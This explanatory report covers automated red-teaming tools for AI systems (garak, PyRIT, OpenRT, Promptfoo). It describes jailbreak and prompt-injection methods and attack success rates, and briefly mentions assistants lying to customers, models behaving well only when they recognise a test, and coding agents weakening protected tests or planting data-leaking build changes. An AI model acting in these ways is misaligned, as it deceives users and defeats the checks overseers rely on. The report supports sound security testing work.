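# Automated red-teaming frameworks for AI systems: what they can do, who uses them and how to forecast their spread

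## What an automated red-teaming framework is

An automated red-teaming framework is reusable software that generates tests for an AI system, runs them against the system and scores the results. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its faults before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and computer security adopted it long before chatbots existed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. This definition covers testing by people as well as by machines, and at first people did most of it.

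### Testing by hand

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise that shows what manual red teaming involves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hired 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and get it to say harmful things. After each turn, the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one, so each turn gave two chances to catch a failure. Most conversations ended within four turns, and workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. The main recruiting platform paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and workers could finish at least two sets an hour.

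They produced 38,961 attacks. At those rates, the wages come to roughly $58,000 to $74,000 for at most 3,900 hours of work, which an AI company can afford. But some 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks, so the large dataset mostly reflected the ideas of a small group. The findings may also no longer describe the model the public uses, because models often change after a test, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Testing the new version by hand means recruiting people again.

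Tests that need experts, such as chemists or lawyers, take more preparation. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI's staff choose the experts, decide which version of the model to show them, write instructions and provide an interface. The staff then sort the findings according to company policy and turn some of them into repeatable tests. Ahmad and colleagues concede that organisations with less money may be unable to do this at scale.

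Zhang (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, finds two arguments for automation in the literature, that it saves money and time and that it spares testers from distressing material (though the workers in Anthropic's exercise mostly enjoyed the task). Zhang argues that software should make human testers more proficient, and that relying on it too heavily takes away the independence that makes them useful. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that people test inconsistently and overlook some lines of attack. OpenAI gives a newer reason in *GPT‑Red* (2026), which is that developers now train sturdier models on successful attacks, and people cannot write enough attacks for this.

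### The first language model to test another

The usual starting point for automated red-teaming is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), by a team working mainly at the AI company DeepMind. The team used one language model to write test questions, which a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered. A classifier (a smaller model that the team had trained to recognise offensive text) then marked the answers.

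In the simplest variant, the team prompted the first model for a list of questions to ask someone and collected half a million. The chatbot gave an offensive reply to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. Only 2.3% of the generated questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in a set that paid human adversaries had written. The generated questions therefore showed that the chatbot could be offensive even without the provocation that people had tended to use. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two methods find different faults and that a developer should use both.

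They then tried to make the questions harder. The most aggressive variant used reinforcement learning, rewarding the question-writing model whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because the model kept repeating one line of questioning that worked. The trade-off between success rate and variety remained in 2024, when OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* described automated attackers as prone either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that fail.

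The team could look for other faults by changing the questions or the check on the answers. It searched for runs of 13 words that also occurred in the chatbot's training data and found 1,709 replies that leaked such text. When the questions were about phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. The classifier was the weak point, because somebody has to sort out the innocent replies it flags, and the bad replies it misses stay hidden however many questions the first model writes.

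### One test, step by step

Current frameworks build on the same three stages. Suppose one is testing an online shop's customer-service assistant, which is built on a language model and can look up orders and issue refunds.

1. The testers choose a forbidden outcome. "The assistant is unsafe" is too vague to check. "The assistant gives one customer's address to another" will do, and the testers can set up a dummy account with an invented address for the purpose.
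2. The attacker, which is the program or model that writes the test inputs, produces a message. It might pose as a relative of the dummy customer.
3. The framework sends the message to the target, the AI model or application under test. Here the target is the whole assistant, with the shop's instructions, its settings and its access to orders. The bare language model might well respond differently.
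4. The judge, another program or model, decides whether the response counts as a failure. For this outcome a simple search for the invented address would catch a verbatim leak. Had the forbidden outcome been "the assistant misleads a customer about refunds", the judge would have to be a model that reads the conversation against written criteria, and it would sometimes get it wrong.
5. If the assistant refused, the attacker may use the refusal to write a better message and try again. Some frameworks skip this step.
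6. The framework records the input, the response, the verdict and the version of the target, so that a developer can reproduce the failure, repair it and run the same test again.

A framework repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times, with different messages and different forbidden outcomes.

The messages fall into a few families, whose names overlap. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as abuse or instructions for a crime. Prompt injection exploits the way an application joins its designer's instructions and text from less trusted sources into one stream, where the model may follow an instruction from the wrong source. Vassilev and colleagues call an injection direct when the user types it, for example a customer who tries to override the shop's refund limit. They call it indirect when someone plants it in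 material that the model will read later, such as a product review, a web page or an email. Practitioners often say just "prompt injection", usually meaning the indirect kind. Indirect injection deserves separate tests because its victim is often the user, who is the adversary in a jailbreak.

### Counting successes

The figure that most frameworks report is the attack success rate. If the judge's verdict *J* is 1 for a failure of the target and 0 otherwise, then over *n* attempts

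attack success rate = (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ) / *n*.

One can also count by scenario, treating a scenario as a success if any attempt in it worked. The two rates can differ widely. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a public site where people try to break AI systems in 30 set challenges. Under 2% of the attempts succeeded, yet users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on. An organisation that worries about a persistent adversary should look at the rate by scenario. A rate reported without its denominator is close to meaningless. Even with denominators, two rates may not be comparable, because studies differ in what they attack and how they judge success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and *What Counts as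 Attack Success?* (2026) examines the problem across 76 papers.

In the Crucible data, users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Automation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because users chose their own method, and those who can write a script are likely to be more skilled to begin with. Mulla and colleagues also labelled any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session of ten or fewer as manual, so the comparison partly reflects persistence. When users working by hand did succeed, they were often about five times faster than those who automated.

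Professional red-teamers seem to have been slow to automate their work. For *Organization Matters* (2025), researchers interviewed 15 red-teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated help but did not rely on the available tools. The sample is small and the tools have changed since, so this is better evidence of the early frameworks' reputation than of what present ones are like.

### Four ways to produce the inputs

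Frameworks differ most in where the attacker's messages come from. In the simplest design, they come from a fixed library. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes software that applies known jailbreaks to a collection of harmful requests and a judge that decides which combinations succeeded. Because the inputs stay the same, testers can run them on two versions of the shop's assistant and compare the results. But fixed inputs reveal only the kinds of failure that someone has already collected, and a developer can train a model to handle them without making it much harder to break. Libraries are a large part of garak and PyRIT, two open-source testing toolkits.

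Other frameworks use a model that revises its attempts. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reviews the best-known methods. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, an attacker model reads the target's reply and rewrites its message. Tree of Attacks with Pruning follows several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones. Crescendo starts with a harmless conversation and escalates. None of these methods needs access to the target's internals, so testers can use them on a finished product. They take more computing per test than a library does, and two runs rarely contain the same inputs because the messages depend on the replies.

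That kind of attacker loses what it learned when the run ends. Developers can instead train a model to attack, so that what it learns is stored in the model itself. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) makes the same distinction, between methods that adapt a jailbreak to the target and custom models rewarded for eliciting bad behaviour. Perez and colleagues' reinforcement-learning variant was an early example of a trained attacker, and GPT-Red, OpenAI's private attack model, is a recent one on a far larger scale. Developers can also reward attacks that differ from earlier ones, which discourages the model from repeating a single method. Training is expensive, though, and real adversaries would want the resulting model.

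The last design is an agent that plans the whole test. With the older toolkits, a person has to pick the attacks, set their parameters, read the logs and write the report. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode built an agent to do these jobs. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses among more than 45 attacks and more than 450 transforms (ways of rewording or re-encoding a message), runs them and reports what it found. Dreadnode has an interest in making its rivals' tools look laborious, but the catalogue of attacks has plainly grown beyond what most operators can remember. People must still triage the results, deciding which of several hundred findings are real risks for the product, as Help Net Security points out in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*.

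These designs are easy to combine. PyRIT, for instance, offers both ready-made transforms and attacks that revise themselves, and a planning agent can use revising methods as tools. A buyer therefore learns more from finding out what a product does after the target refuses than from the product's label.

### Attack and audit

Most of these tests are security tests, which check whether an outside attacker can make the system fail. Behavioural auditing checks whether the system misbehaves when nobody is trying to break it. Suppose the shop tells its assistant to keep refunds low, and a customer politely asks whether she is entitled to one. If the assistant lies to her, a security test may well miss the fault, because nobody has attacked the system. Petri, which Anthropic launched in 2025 for automated audits of model behaviour, tests for tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling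 users what they want to hear).

Security testing and auditing overlap. Petri also tests whether a model cooperates with harmful requests, as a security tester would, and Perez and colleagues' half a million mostly harmless questions were closer to an audit than to an attack. Still, the difference affects how far one can trust a good result. A security tester who gets the assistant to hand over the address has shown that it can happen, whether or not the assistant recognised the test. An auditor who sees no lies has to consider that the assistant may be honest only because it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added measures to make the simulated situations more realistic.

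## garak and PyRIT, two open-source testing toolkits

garak and PyRIT do mostly security testing. Both are free Python toolkits that an operator has to configure and run, unlike the planning agent that Dheekonda and colleagues built. They suit different jobs. garak is a scanner, which sends a large stock of prepared attacks to a system and lists the ones that worked. PyRIT is closer to a box of parts, from which a red-teamer assembles an attack on one particular product.

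### garak

Leon Derczynski of the IT University of Copenhagen wrote garak in spring 2023, during a sabbatical at the University of Washington, and released it on 13 June that year, according to the Wikipedia article *Garak (software)*. Nvidia now maintains it and has hosted the code since November 2024. The name is short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. It is also the name of a Star Trek character, as the review site AppSec Santa notes.

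Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled garak on Nmap, a program that finds the machines on a network by sending out packets and analysing the replies. garak's probes send prompts instead. Each probe holds up to thousands of prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure, such as jailbreaks, prompt injection or leaks of training data. Another probe tests for a fault of coding assistants, which sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist and whose names a criminal could then register.

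A generator connects garak to the target. The name refers to generating responses, not attacks. The target can be anything that returns text, from a small model on a laptop to a company's finished chatbot. Detectors assess the responses. Some search for telltale words, some are classifiers, and the one for invented packages looks up package names in the public package index. The harness manages the whole test. By default it runs the probes one at a time and applies each probe's recommended detectors to the responses. Optional components called buffs alter the prompts before they reach the target, for instance by paraphrasing them.

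Every probe comes with its own detectors, so a security team that knows little about machine learning can run hundreds of tests without working out how to judge the results. But these detectors can define failure too narrowly. Some jailbreak detectors look for stock phrases that a model tends to produce after a successful jailbreak, so a model that complied in other words would pass. Derczynski and colleagues concede that detectors of this kind catch a single known problem and do not generalise.

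garak also includes a probe that writes its own prompts instead of following a script. Its developers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on conversations in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had got an assistant to misbehave, then had it talk to seven other models. It drew toxic replies from all seven, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for an open model called OPT. But model developers had already used the same conversations to make their models safer, which made the attacks less effective. garak therefore logs successful attacks so that users can retrain the attacker on newer examples.

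### PyRIT

Microsoft established its AI Red Team in 2018 and released Counterfit, a testing tool for older kinds of machine learning, in 2021. Counterfit did not meet the team's needs when generative models arrived. PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, began as a set of one-off scripts to meet those needs. Microsoft (2024) made PyRIT public on 22 February 2024 and acknowledged garak as earlier work of the same kind.

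*PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) divides the toolkit into six components, including targets, datasets, converters and scorers. A target is anything the software can send a message to. It is usually the system under attack, but it can also be a model playing attacker or judge, or an inbox or web page where the tester plants an instruction for a model to find. Planting instructions this way lets PyRIT test indirect prompt injection. Datasets supply the prompts, including templates of known jailbreaks. Converters change a prompt before it is sent by translating it, putting it into a cipher, altering its tone, or turning it into speech or a picture. A scorer uses a rule, a classifier or a language model to judge the response, and returns true or false, a number on a scale, or a category.

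Memory stores every message with its response. It keeps both the original and the converted wording, because a reviewer who sees only the enciphered version may not know what the attacker was asking for. The last component, the orchestrator, combines the others into an attack. A single-turn attack sends one message and scores one response. In a multi-turn attack, a language model continues the exchange and adapts to the responses. PyRIT includes ready-made versions of Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, Tree of Attacks with Pruning and Crescendo.

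Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated PyRIT on Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four of ten levels. This is a modest result, because Gandalf keeps no memory of earlier messages and so cannot detect repeated attempts. The language model acting as scorer proved useful on the first level, where it recognised a password given in a disguised spelling that a plain text search would have missed.

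### One goal through both tools

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example wants to know whether its assistant will give away the dummy customer's address.

To use garak, the operator first describes how to connect to the assistant in a short configuration file. The quickest next step is to run every active probe, which garak does by default. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial from the software company Red Hat, recommends this kind of first scan to a team that has just launched an internal chatbot. The scan would show whether well-known jailbreaks work on the shop's assistant, but it would not answer the question about the address, because none of the ready-made probes refers to the dummy customer.

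So the operator has to write a probe, say 40 messages that ask for the address under various pretexts, and a detector that searches the responses for it. The same message can get different responses, so garak sends each one five times by default, for a total of 200 responses. If six of them contain the address, garak marks the probe as failed and prints a failure rate of 3%. It writes all 200 attempts to a report log and the six failures to a separate "hit log". It also summarises the run on a web page, which can group results under several published lists of risks. Derczynski and colleagues warn that the choice of list changes which categories look worst.

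With PyRIT, the operator can have a second model write the attack messages. The operator supplies this attacker model, a connection to the assistant, a sentence stating the goal, a scorer and an attack method, such as Crescendo. The attacker opens a conversation, and the scorer checks each response until the assistant reveals the address or the attack reaches its limit. PyRIT saves the scored conversations in a database that the operator can search or export. If three of 20 conversations ended in a leak, the attack success rate would be 15%. That rate is a share of whole conversations, while garak's 3% is a share of single messages, so the difference doesn't mean PyRIT is five times as effective.

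### What Microsoft's red team learned

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRIT in regular use at Microsoft. By October 2024 the company's red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, a volume that made fully manual testing impractical. The paper reports that PyRIT helped the team find serious vulnerabilities faster and try more techniques on each product. The team could also send the same prompt many times to estimate how often it would cause a failure. In Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, an engineer who works on the tooling describes his job as taking the tedium out of the work.

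PyRIT's share of the work is harder to establish. The tally of operations starts in 2021, the year Counterfit was released. At a conference in October 2024, Lopez Munoz and colleagues credited PyRIT with more than 100 operations, which is hard to reconcile with the tally's total of just over 80. PyRIT was used heavily, but one probably can't be more precise than that.

The team built PyRIT, so its reservations about the tool are more informative than its praise. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model could score simple things, such as whether a response contained hate speech, but was less reliable on responses about medicine, cybersecurity or chemical weapons. The team brought in specialists for those.

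Other faults lay outside the model. One video-processing application used an outdated media component that might have let a malicious file reach internal systems, and prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. In another operation, the team chained several prompt injections to extract private data. It wrote them by hand because the attack depended on understanding how the parts of the product fitted together.

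People also had to decide what counted as harm. The team played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative, and worked with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for how a chatbot should reply. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times. Machines do this sort of work well, but people chose the prompts and labelled the pictures.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that tools like PyRIT should support human testers, not replace them. Their evidence comes from case studies, and they did not compare tests of the same product with and without people. As members of a red team, they also have some interest in concluding that red teams are indispensable. Their point about specialists may be the most dated, because it rests on the models of 2024. Their point about the video component still looks sound, since a tool that attacks through conversation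 will miss flaws that can't be reached that way.

### Testing agents with PyRIT

That limitation matters more when the target can take actions. Suppose an attacker tries to persuade the shop's assistant to refund the same order twice. PyRIT reads the assistant's text, so it would record "I have issued the refund" whether or not any money had moved. If the assistant refused in writing but issued the refund, PyRIT would score the attack as a failure.

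The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, worked with the AI Exchange of OWASP, a software-security foundation, on *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026). The Alliance's researchers set PyRIT up to test GPT-4 and models on Microsoft's Azure service, and compared its features with their own guide to testing agents, which covers 12 categories of threat. They put PyRIT's coverage at more than 95% for core red-teaming tasks, such as sending prompts and scoring responses, 80% for tests of how an agent responds in words to manipulation, and 40% for checks of what the agent actually does. These percentages rate PyRIT's features, not the share of faults it would find.

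PyRIT could not detect which tools an agent called, or whether the agent's permissions or stored memories had changed. It tested one target at a time, so it could not reproduce attacks that depend on several agents interacting. It could hold long conversations but had no built-in way to detect drift in an agent's behaviour over a long task. To close these gaps, an operator has to connect PyRIT to the agent's activity records. In the refund example, that means checking the shop's payment system.

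The Alliance also found PyRIT difficult for beginners. Many established models refuse to write attacks, so the operator has to find one that will write them well and another that judges well. The researchers rated built-in reporting at only 30%, because PyRIT collected plenty of data but left users to turn it into a report a manager could read.

### The 2026 versions

The Alliance published its assessment on 15 June 2026, and PyRIT 1.0.0 followed on 24 July. *PyRIT Assess*, a review of the toolkit by the consultancy Rubinlake, describes a new catalogue-like structure for attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers, along with some techniques that Microsoft's developers adopted from garak. The release also renamed basic concepts and dropped compatibility with older versions, so teams have to rewrite their existing scripts.

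Microsoft's documentation for *PyRIT* 1.2.1 lists a command-line scanner for repeatable assessments and a graphical interface for reviewing results. These partly address the complaints about difficulty and reporting. The Alliance had also complained that PyRIT connected directly to little besides OpenAI and Azure models. It now connects to models from Anthropic, Google, Amazon's cloud service and others, and it can operate a complete application through a web browser. Testing through a browser covers more of a product than connecting to the model alone, but it still would not reveal actions behind the page, such as a refund going through. Microsoft has also added tests for agents, in public preview, to the AI Red Teaming Agent, a part of its Foundry service that incorporates PyRIT.

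garak has moved in PyRIT's direction. Version 0.14.0, in February 2026, brought redesigned web reports. The documentation for version 0.18.0, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, counts more than 190 probes, among them some for agents, images and audio, and several that adapt to the target's replies. In 2024 all the probes were in English, and garak can now translate them. The old distinction between a scanner and a box of parts still describes what each tool does best, but each now does some of the other's job.

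### OpenRT and its 37 methods

Derczynski and colleagues think it would be "pointless" to use garak's results as a benchmark, because every operator configures the tool differently and a response that is a failure in one product may be harmless in another. In *OpenRT*, by contrast, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory set out to produce comparable results. They gathered 37 published attack methods into one open-source framework and ran them under the same conditions.

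They attacked 20 models with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model, wrote the attacks for methods that needed a model to write them. GPT-4o mini scored the responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and only a 5 counted as a success. The published results cover 35 of the 37 methods, leaving out two that need access to a model's internals. Ten of the models were tested with only the 26 text-based methods, so their averages are not strictly comparable with those of the ten that also accept images.

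The average attack success rate, meaning the share of requests for which a method eventually got full compliance, was 49.14%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 13.44%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the highest, 72.46%. The table gives selected rates from Wang and colleagues, in percent. The means for GPT-5.1 and Mistral Large 3 are calculated from the study's full results.

| Attack method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Mistral Large 3 |
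|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken (combines fixed templates) | 0.0 | 29.5 | 7.0 | 98.5 |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 8.0 | 23.5 | 11.0 | 74.5 |
| Crescendo | 9.0 | 51.0 | 32.5 | 61.0 |
| Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement | 13.0 | 72.5 | 38.5 | 78.0 |
| Mousetrap (buries the request in nested logic) | 0.0 | 71.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| X-Teaming (several cooperating attackers) | 47.5 | 95.5 | 75.5 | 91.0 |
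| EvoSynth (evolves programs that write attacks) | 74.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Mean of 35 methods | 13.4 | 36.7 | 22.9 | 62.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that static, template-based attacks are becoming less effective while adaptive ones dominate. That is fair for the most robust models, but fixed templates worked on Mistral Large 3 almost every time. Adaptive attacks can also fail, as the figures for Tree of Attacks with Pruning show.

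EvoSynth's scores warrant some caution. It reached 100% on 18 of the 20 models, but several of its inventors also co-wrote OpenRT, and one small model judged every response. A method that keeps trying until a judge records success will count some of the judge's mistakes as successes. Wang and colleagues' comparison with other frameworks is also not entirely fair, because it lists PyRIT as handling only text, although PyRIT could already convert prompts into images and speech in 2024. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a better guide to the methods than to the models people use now.

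### Do fixed probes find only known faults?

Derczynski and colleagues largely accept the criticism that a library of old attacks can find only old faults, and they describe audits that follow a set plan as brittle.

OpenRT's results show how misleading a clean scan could be. Eleven of the 35 methods never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, while EvoSynth succeeded on 74% of requests. A tester who had tried only the eleven would have found no flaws. Passing garak's fixed probes is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand a determined attacker.

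The usual reply is that fixed tests are meant to catch faults that appear or return when a system is updated. OpenRT allows a rough check of this because it includes both GPT-5.1 and its successor, GPT-5.2. The mean attack success rate fell from about 37% on the older model to 23% on the newer one, but eight of the 35 methods worked better on the newer model. Most of these increases were small, but Mousetrap rose from 71% to 97.5% and Chain of Attack from zero to 15.5%. A developer who repeated the same tests on each version would have seen these two increases, which don't show up in the average.

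An attack that failed last year can also start to work because the model has become more capable. According to NVIDIA's documentation, ChatGPT is much more susceptible than an early GPT-3 model to prompts in various encodings. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a weak model cannot decode the message and so cannot obey it. A model may therefore pass such a test only because it cannot yet decode the prompt, which is a good reason to keep apparently useless probes in the library.

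Still, the reply holds only if the test can detect a change, and that takes more repetition than garak's default. If a fault shows up in a share *p* of the responses to a message, and the responses are independent, then sending the message *k* times will reveal the fault at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a fault appears in 2% of responses, five tries have about a 10% chance of showing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 150 tries. With five tries per message, a shop could easily see a clean result before an update and a failure after it, or the other way round, even if the fault was equally common both times.

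Fixed tests are cheap to repeat. Against GPT-5.2, the template-based methods in OpenRT used fewer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), while GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly mutates its prompts, used 9.44 million and succeeded on 11% of requests. A team could afford to run template-based tests after every update, but a method like GPTFuzzer only occasionally.

The two kinds of testing also inform each other. Once PyRIT has found a new way to extract the dummy customer's address, the shop can save the messages and send them to every later version of the assistant. This works best for single messages, because in a longer conversation the updated assistant may answer differently, and the saved follow-ups will no longer make sense. The scoring also has to be consistent. Rubinlake advises against letting PyRIT's verdicts automatically block a software release while language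 models do the scoring, and suggests nightly runs whose findings a security engineer reviews. A plain text search for the invented address gives consistent results, so the shop could let it block a release.

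## Promptfoo and testing during software development

Promptfoo is an open-source testing tool that can automatically block a release when an AI application fails a test. It uses many of the same kinds of attack as garak and PyRIT, but its founders intended it more for application developers than for professional red-teamers. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy the company behind Promptfoo, which many people use to test models from OpenAI's rivals.

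### From configuration file to verdict

A developer first writes a configuration file, a short text file that can sit beside the application's code. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, the file specifies the target, the application's purpose, and the plugins and strategies to use.

A plugin generates inputs that test for one kind of fault. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* listed 157 of them in early 2026, for faults ranging from hate speech to praise for a competitor. The online shop might choose four. One tests whether the assistant gives personal data to someone who tells it a false story, another whether it makes commitments that the shop never authorised, and a third whether it obeys instructions planted in material it reads. The fourth tests a custom policy, which is a rule the developer writes in ordinary language, such as "never give one customer's address to another".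 A language model uses a description of the shop to tailor the inputs to it, whereas garak's ready-made probes could not be tailored in this way.

Strategies change how those inputs reach the target. Simple ones encode a message, while elaborate ones involve a whole conversation. By default, Promptfoo generates five inputs for each plugin, applies two jailbreak strategies to them and keeps the originals. Four plugins would give 20 inputs, and if each strategy made one new version of every input, the shop would have 60 tests.

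According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the program on the developer's machine requests attacks from Promptfoo's cloud service and sends them to the target. If an attack doesn't succeed, the program can prepare a follow-up that draws on the earlier attempts, and it stops at the first success or at a set limit. The target's failure rate in such a run is therefore closer to a rate per scenario than a rate per attempt.

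The judge, which Promptfoo calls the grader, is usually another language model. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a walkthrough from a security company, shows the grader as a third model alongside the target and the attacker. Developers can correct the grader with written guidance or with sample responses marked as passes and failures. In one of Promptfoo's examples, a bank's assistant may discuss investment funds by name and fails only if it gives specific investment advice. Without this guidance, a grader might fail the assistant for discussing a fund, which is part of its job.

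In another example, the response "I've signed the contract for you" counts as a failure, whether or not the assistant signed anything. The Cloud Security Alliance found the same weakness in PyRIT. According to its *Release Notes*, Promptfoo partly addressed this in July 2025 by letting developers include an application's own activity records in their checks. If the shop's assistant keeps such records, a test could check them for the refund.

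### How a failed test blocks a release

Many software teams use continuous integration, in which a server runs a set of tests whenever a developer submits a change. Promptfoo can run as one of those tests. If it reports a failure, a short script exits with an error and the server marks the change as failed. A team that requires a pass then cannot release the change until someone fixes it or overrides the rule.

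The sample scripts in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* run ordinary quality tests when someone proposes a change to the application's prompts or to the configuration file, and they run red-team scans every night. A team can also scan on every change, but then it has to wait for the results. Generating the attacks alone usually takes about five minutes, according to Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*. With only nightly scans, a programmer could change a shop's refund code in the morning and release it at noon, before a scan could block it.

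The team also has to decide how many failures should block a release. Promptfoo's samples for quality tests include a rule that stops the build if any test fails and another that stops it if fewer than 95% pass. Neither works well for the shop's 60 tests. Under the 95% rule, the assistant could give away the customer's address three times and still pass. Under the stricter rule, the grader's mistakes become the problem. If it wrongly failed 1% of good responses, and its mistakes were independent, a faultless assistant would be blocked with probability

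1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%.

Developers who see that many false alarms will probably start overriding the rule. The shop would do better to block a release only when the test that searches the text for the invented address fails, and to have someone read the other failures.

Tests can also break down without passing or failing, for instance because a password has expired. Promptfoo counts these as errors, separately from failures, but its sample script for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, checks only the number of failures. That check alone would pass a run in which every test broke down. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, warns of the same danger for teams switching testing services, because a test that never ran is harder to notice than one that failed.

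Promptfoo's standard red-team command also generates new attacks each time it runs, so the shop has to use a separate command that reruns saved attacks to compare two versions of its assistant.

Coding agents, which write and change software, can pass a test by weakening it. Promptfoo has 13 plugins that look for faults in these agents. One checks whether the agent alters protected tests instead of fixing the code, and another checks whether it plants changes in the automated build that leak data later.

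### From a side project to OpenAI

Ian Webster began Promptfoo while leading the language-model engineering team at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users. Existing security scanners could not test for prompt injection or for chatbots making unauthorized promises. Webster wrote his own tool on nights and weekends, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. In 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo, a former head of AI at an identity-verification company, turned it into a business with $5 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They raised another $18.4 million in July 2025 in a round led by Insight Partners.

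OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, which by then had 23 employees. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported that the price was undisclosed. OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its month-old platform for companies that build and run AI agents. The sale was subject to closing conditions, but it seems to have gone through within a week, because Promptfoo posted a notice dated 16 March that it had joined OpenAI.

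The code has kept its MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and resell it. Promptfoo also still works with rival models. In its current guide to automated testing, the same tests run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Promptfoo*, a review by Cankurt updated in November 2026, lists a free core, a paid tier for companies and support for several providers.

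The larger change since the purchase came on 3 June, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, a hosted service in which developers scored the output of their applications, and recommended Promptfoo instead. According to OpenAI's *Working with evals*, Evals was due to become read-only for existing users on 31 October and to close on 30 November. OpenAI instructs developers who switch to rebuild each test by hand and recheck its grader before relying on it. Many of these developers will presumably use Promptfoo to check quality and never run an attack, but they will still add to its number of users.

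### How many people use it?

Published figures for Promptfoo's users differ, sometimes within a single page. *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack* (Webster and D'Angelo, July 2025) gives two different counts of large companies. Insight Partners' press release on the same funding round, *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025), gives a lower number of developers. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* (Webster and D'Angelo, March 2026) gives much higher figures. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the industry analyst Ashley gave another number in *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* (2026). The Fortune 500 is a list of the largest American companies by revenue.

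| Source | Date of figures | Developers | Fortune 500 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight Partners | July 2025 | over 100,000 using the open-source tools | more than 30 |
| Webster and D'Angelo | July 2025 | over 125,000, who "use" it in one place and "have downloaded" it in another | more than 30 in one place, 40 or more in another |
| The Next Web | July 2025, repeated in March 2026 | more than 125,000 | 30-plus |
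| Webster and D'Angelo | March 2026 | more than 350,000 in all, 130,000 active each month | teams at more than 25% |
| Ashley | March 2026 | over 150,000 open-source users | more than 25% |

The Next Web's figures are older than the founders', which explains much of the gap between them. The Next Web put its figures at the top of its article on the purchase and explained further down that they came from the July funding round. If both sets are accurate, the number of developers almost tripled in about eight months, and the number of Fortune 500 companies rose from 30 or 40 to more than 125, a quarter of the list.

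Some of that second increase may come from a change of definition. In July, Webster and D'Angelo counted companies that ran Promptfoo in production, but in March they counted companies with teams that "rely on it", which might include companies where only one small team uses the free version.

Webster and D'Angelo do not explain how they counted developers, but Promptfoo's *Telemetry* describes the usage data the company receives. By default, the software reports each time someone runs a command, along with the version and whether the command ran in an automated build. If the user has an account, the software also sends their email address, which would often reveal their employer. It does not send prompts or test cases, and users can turn the reporting off.

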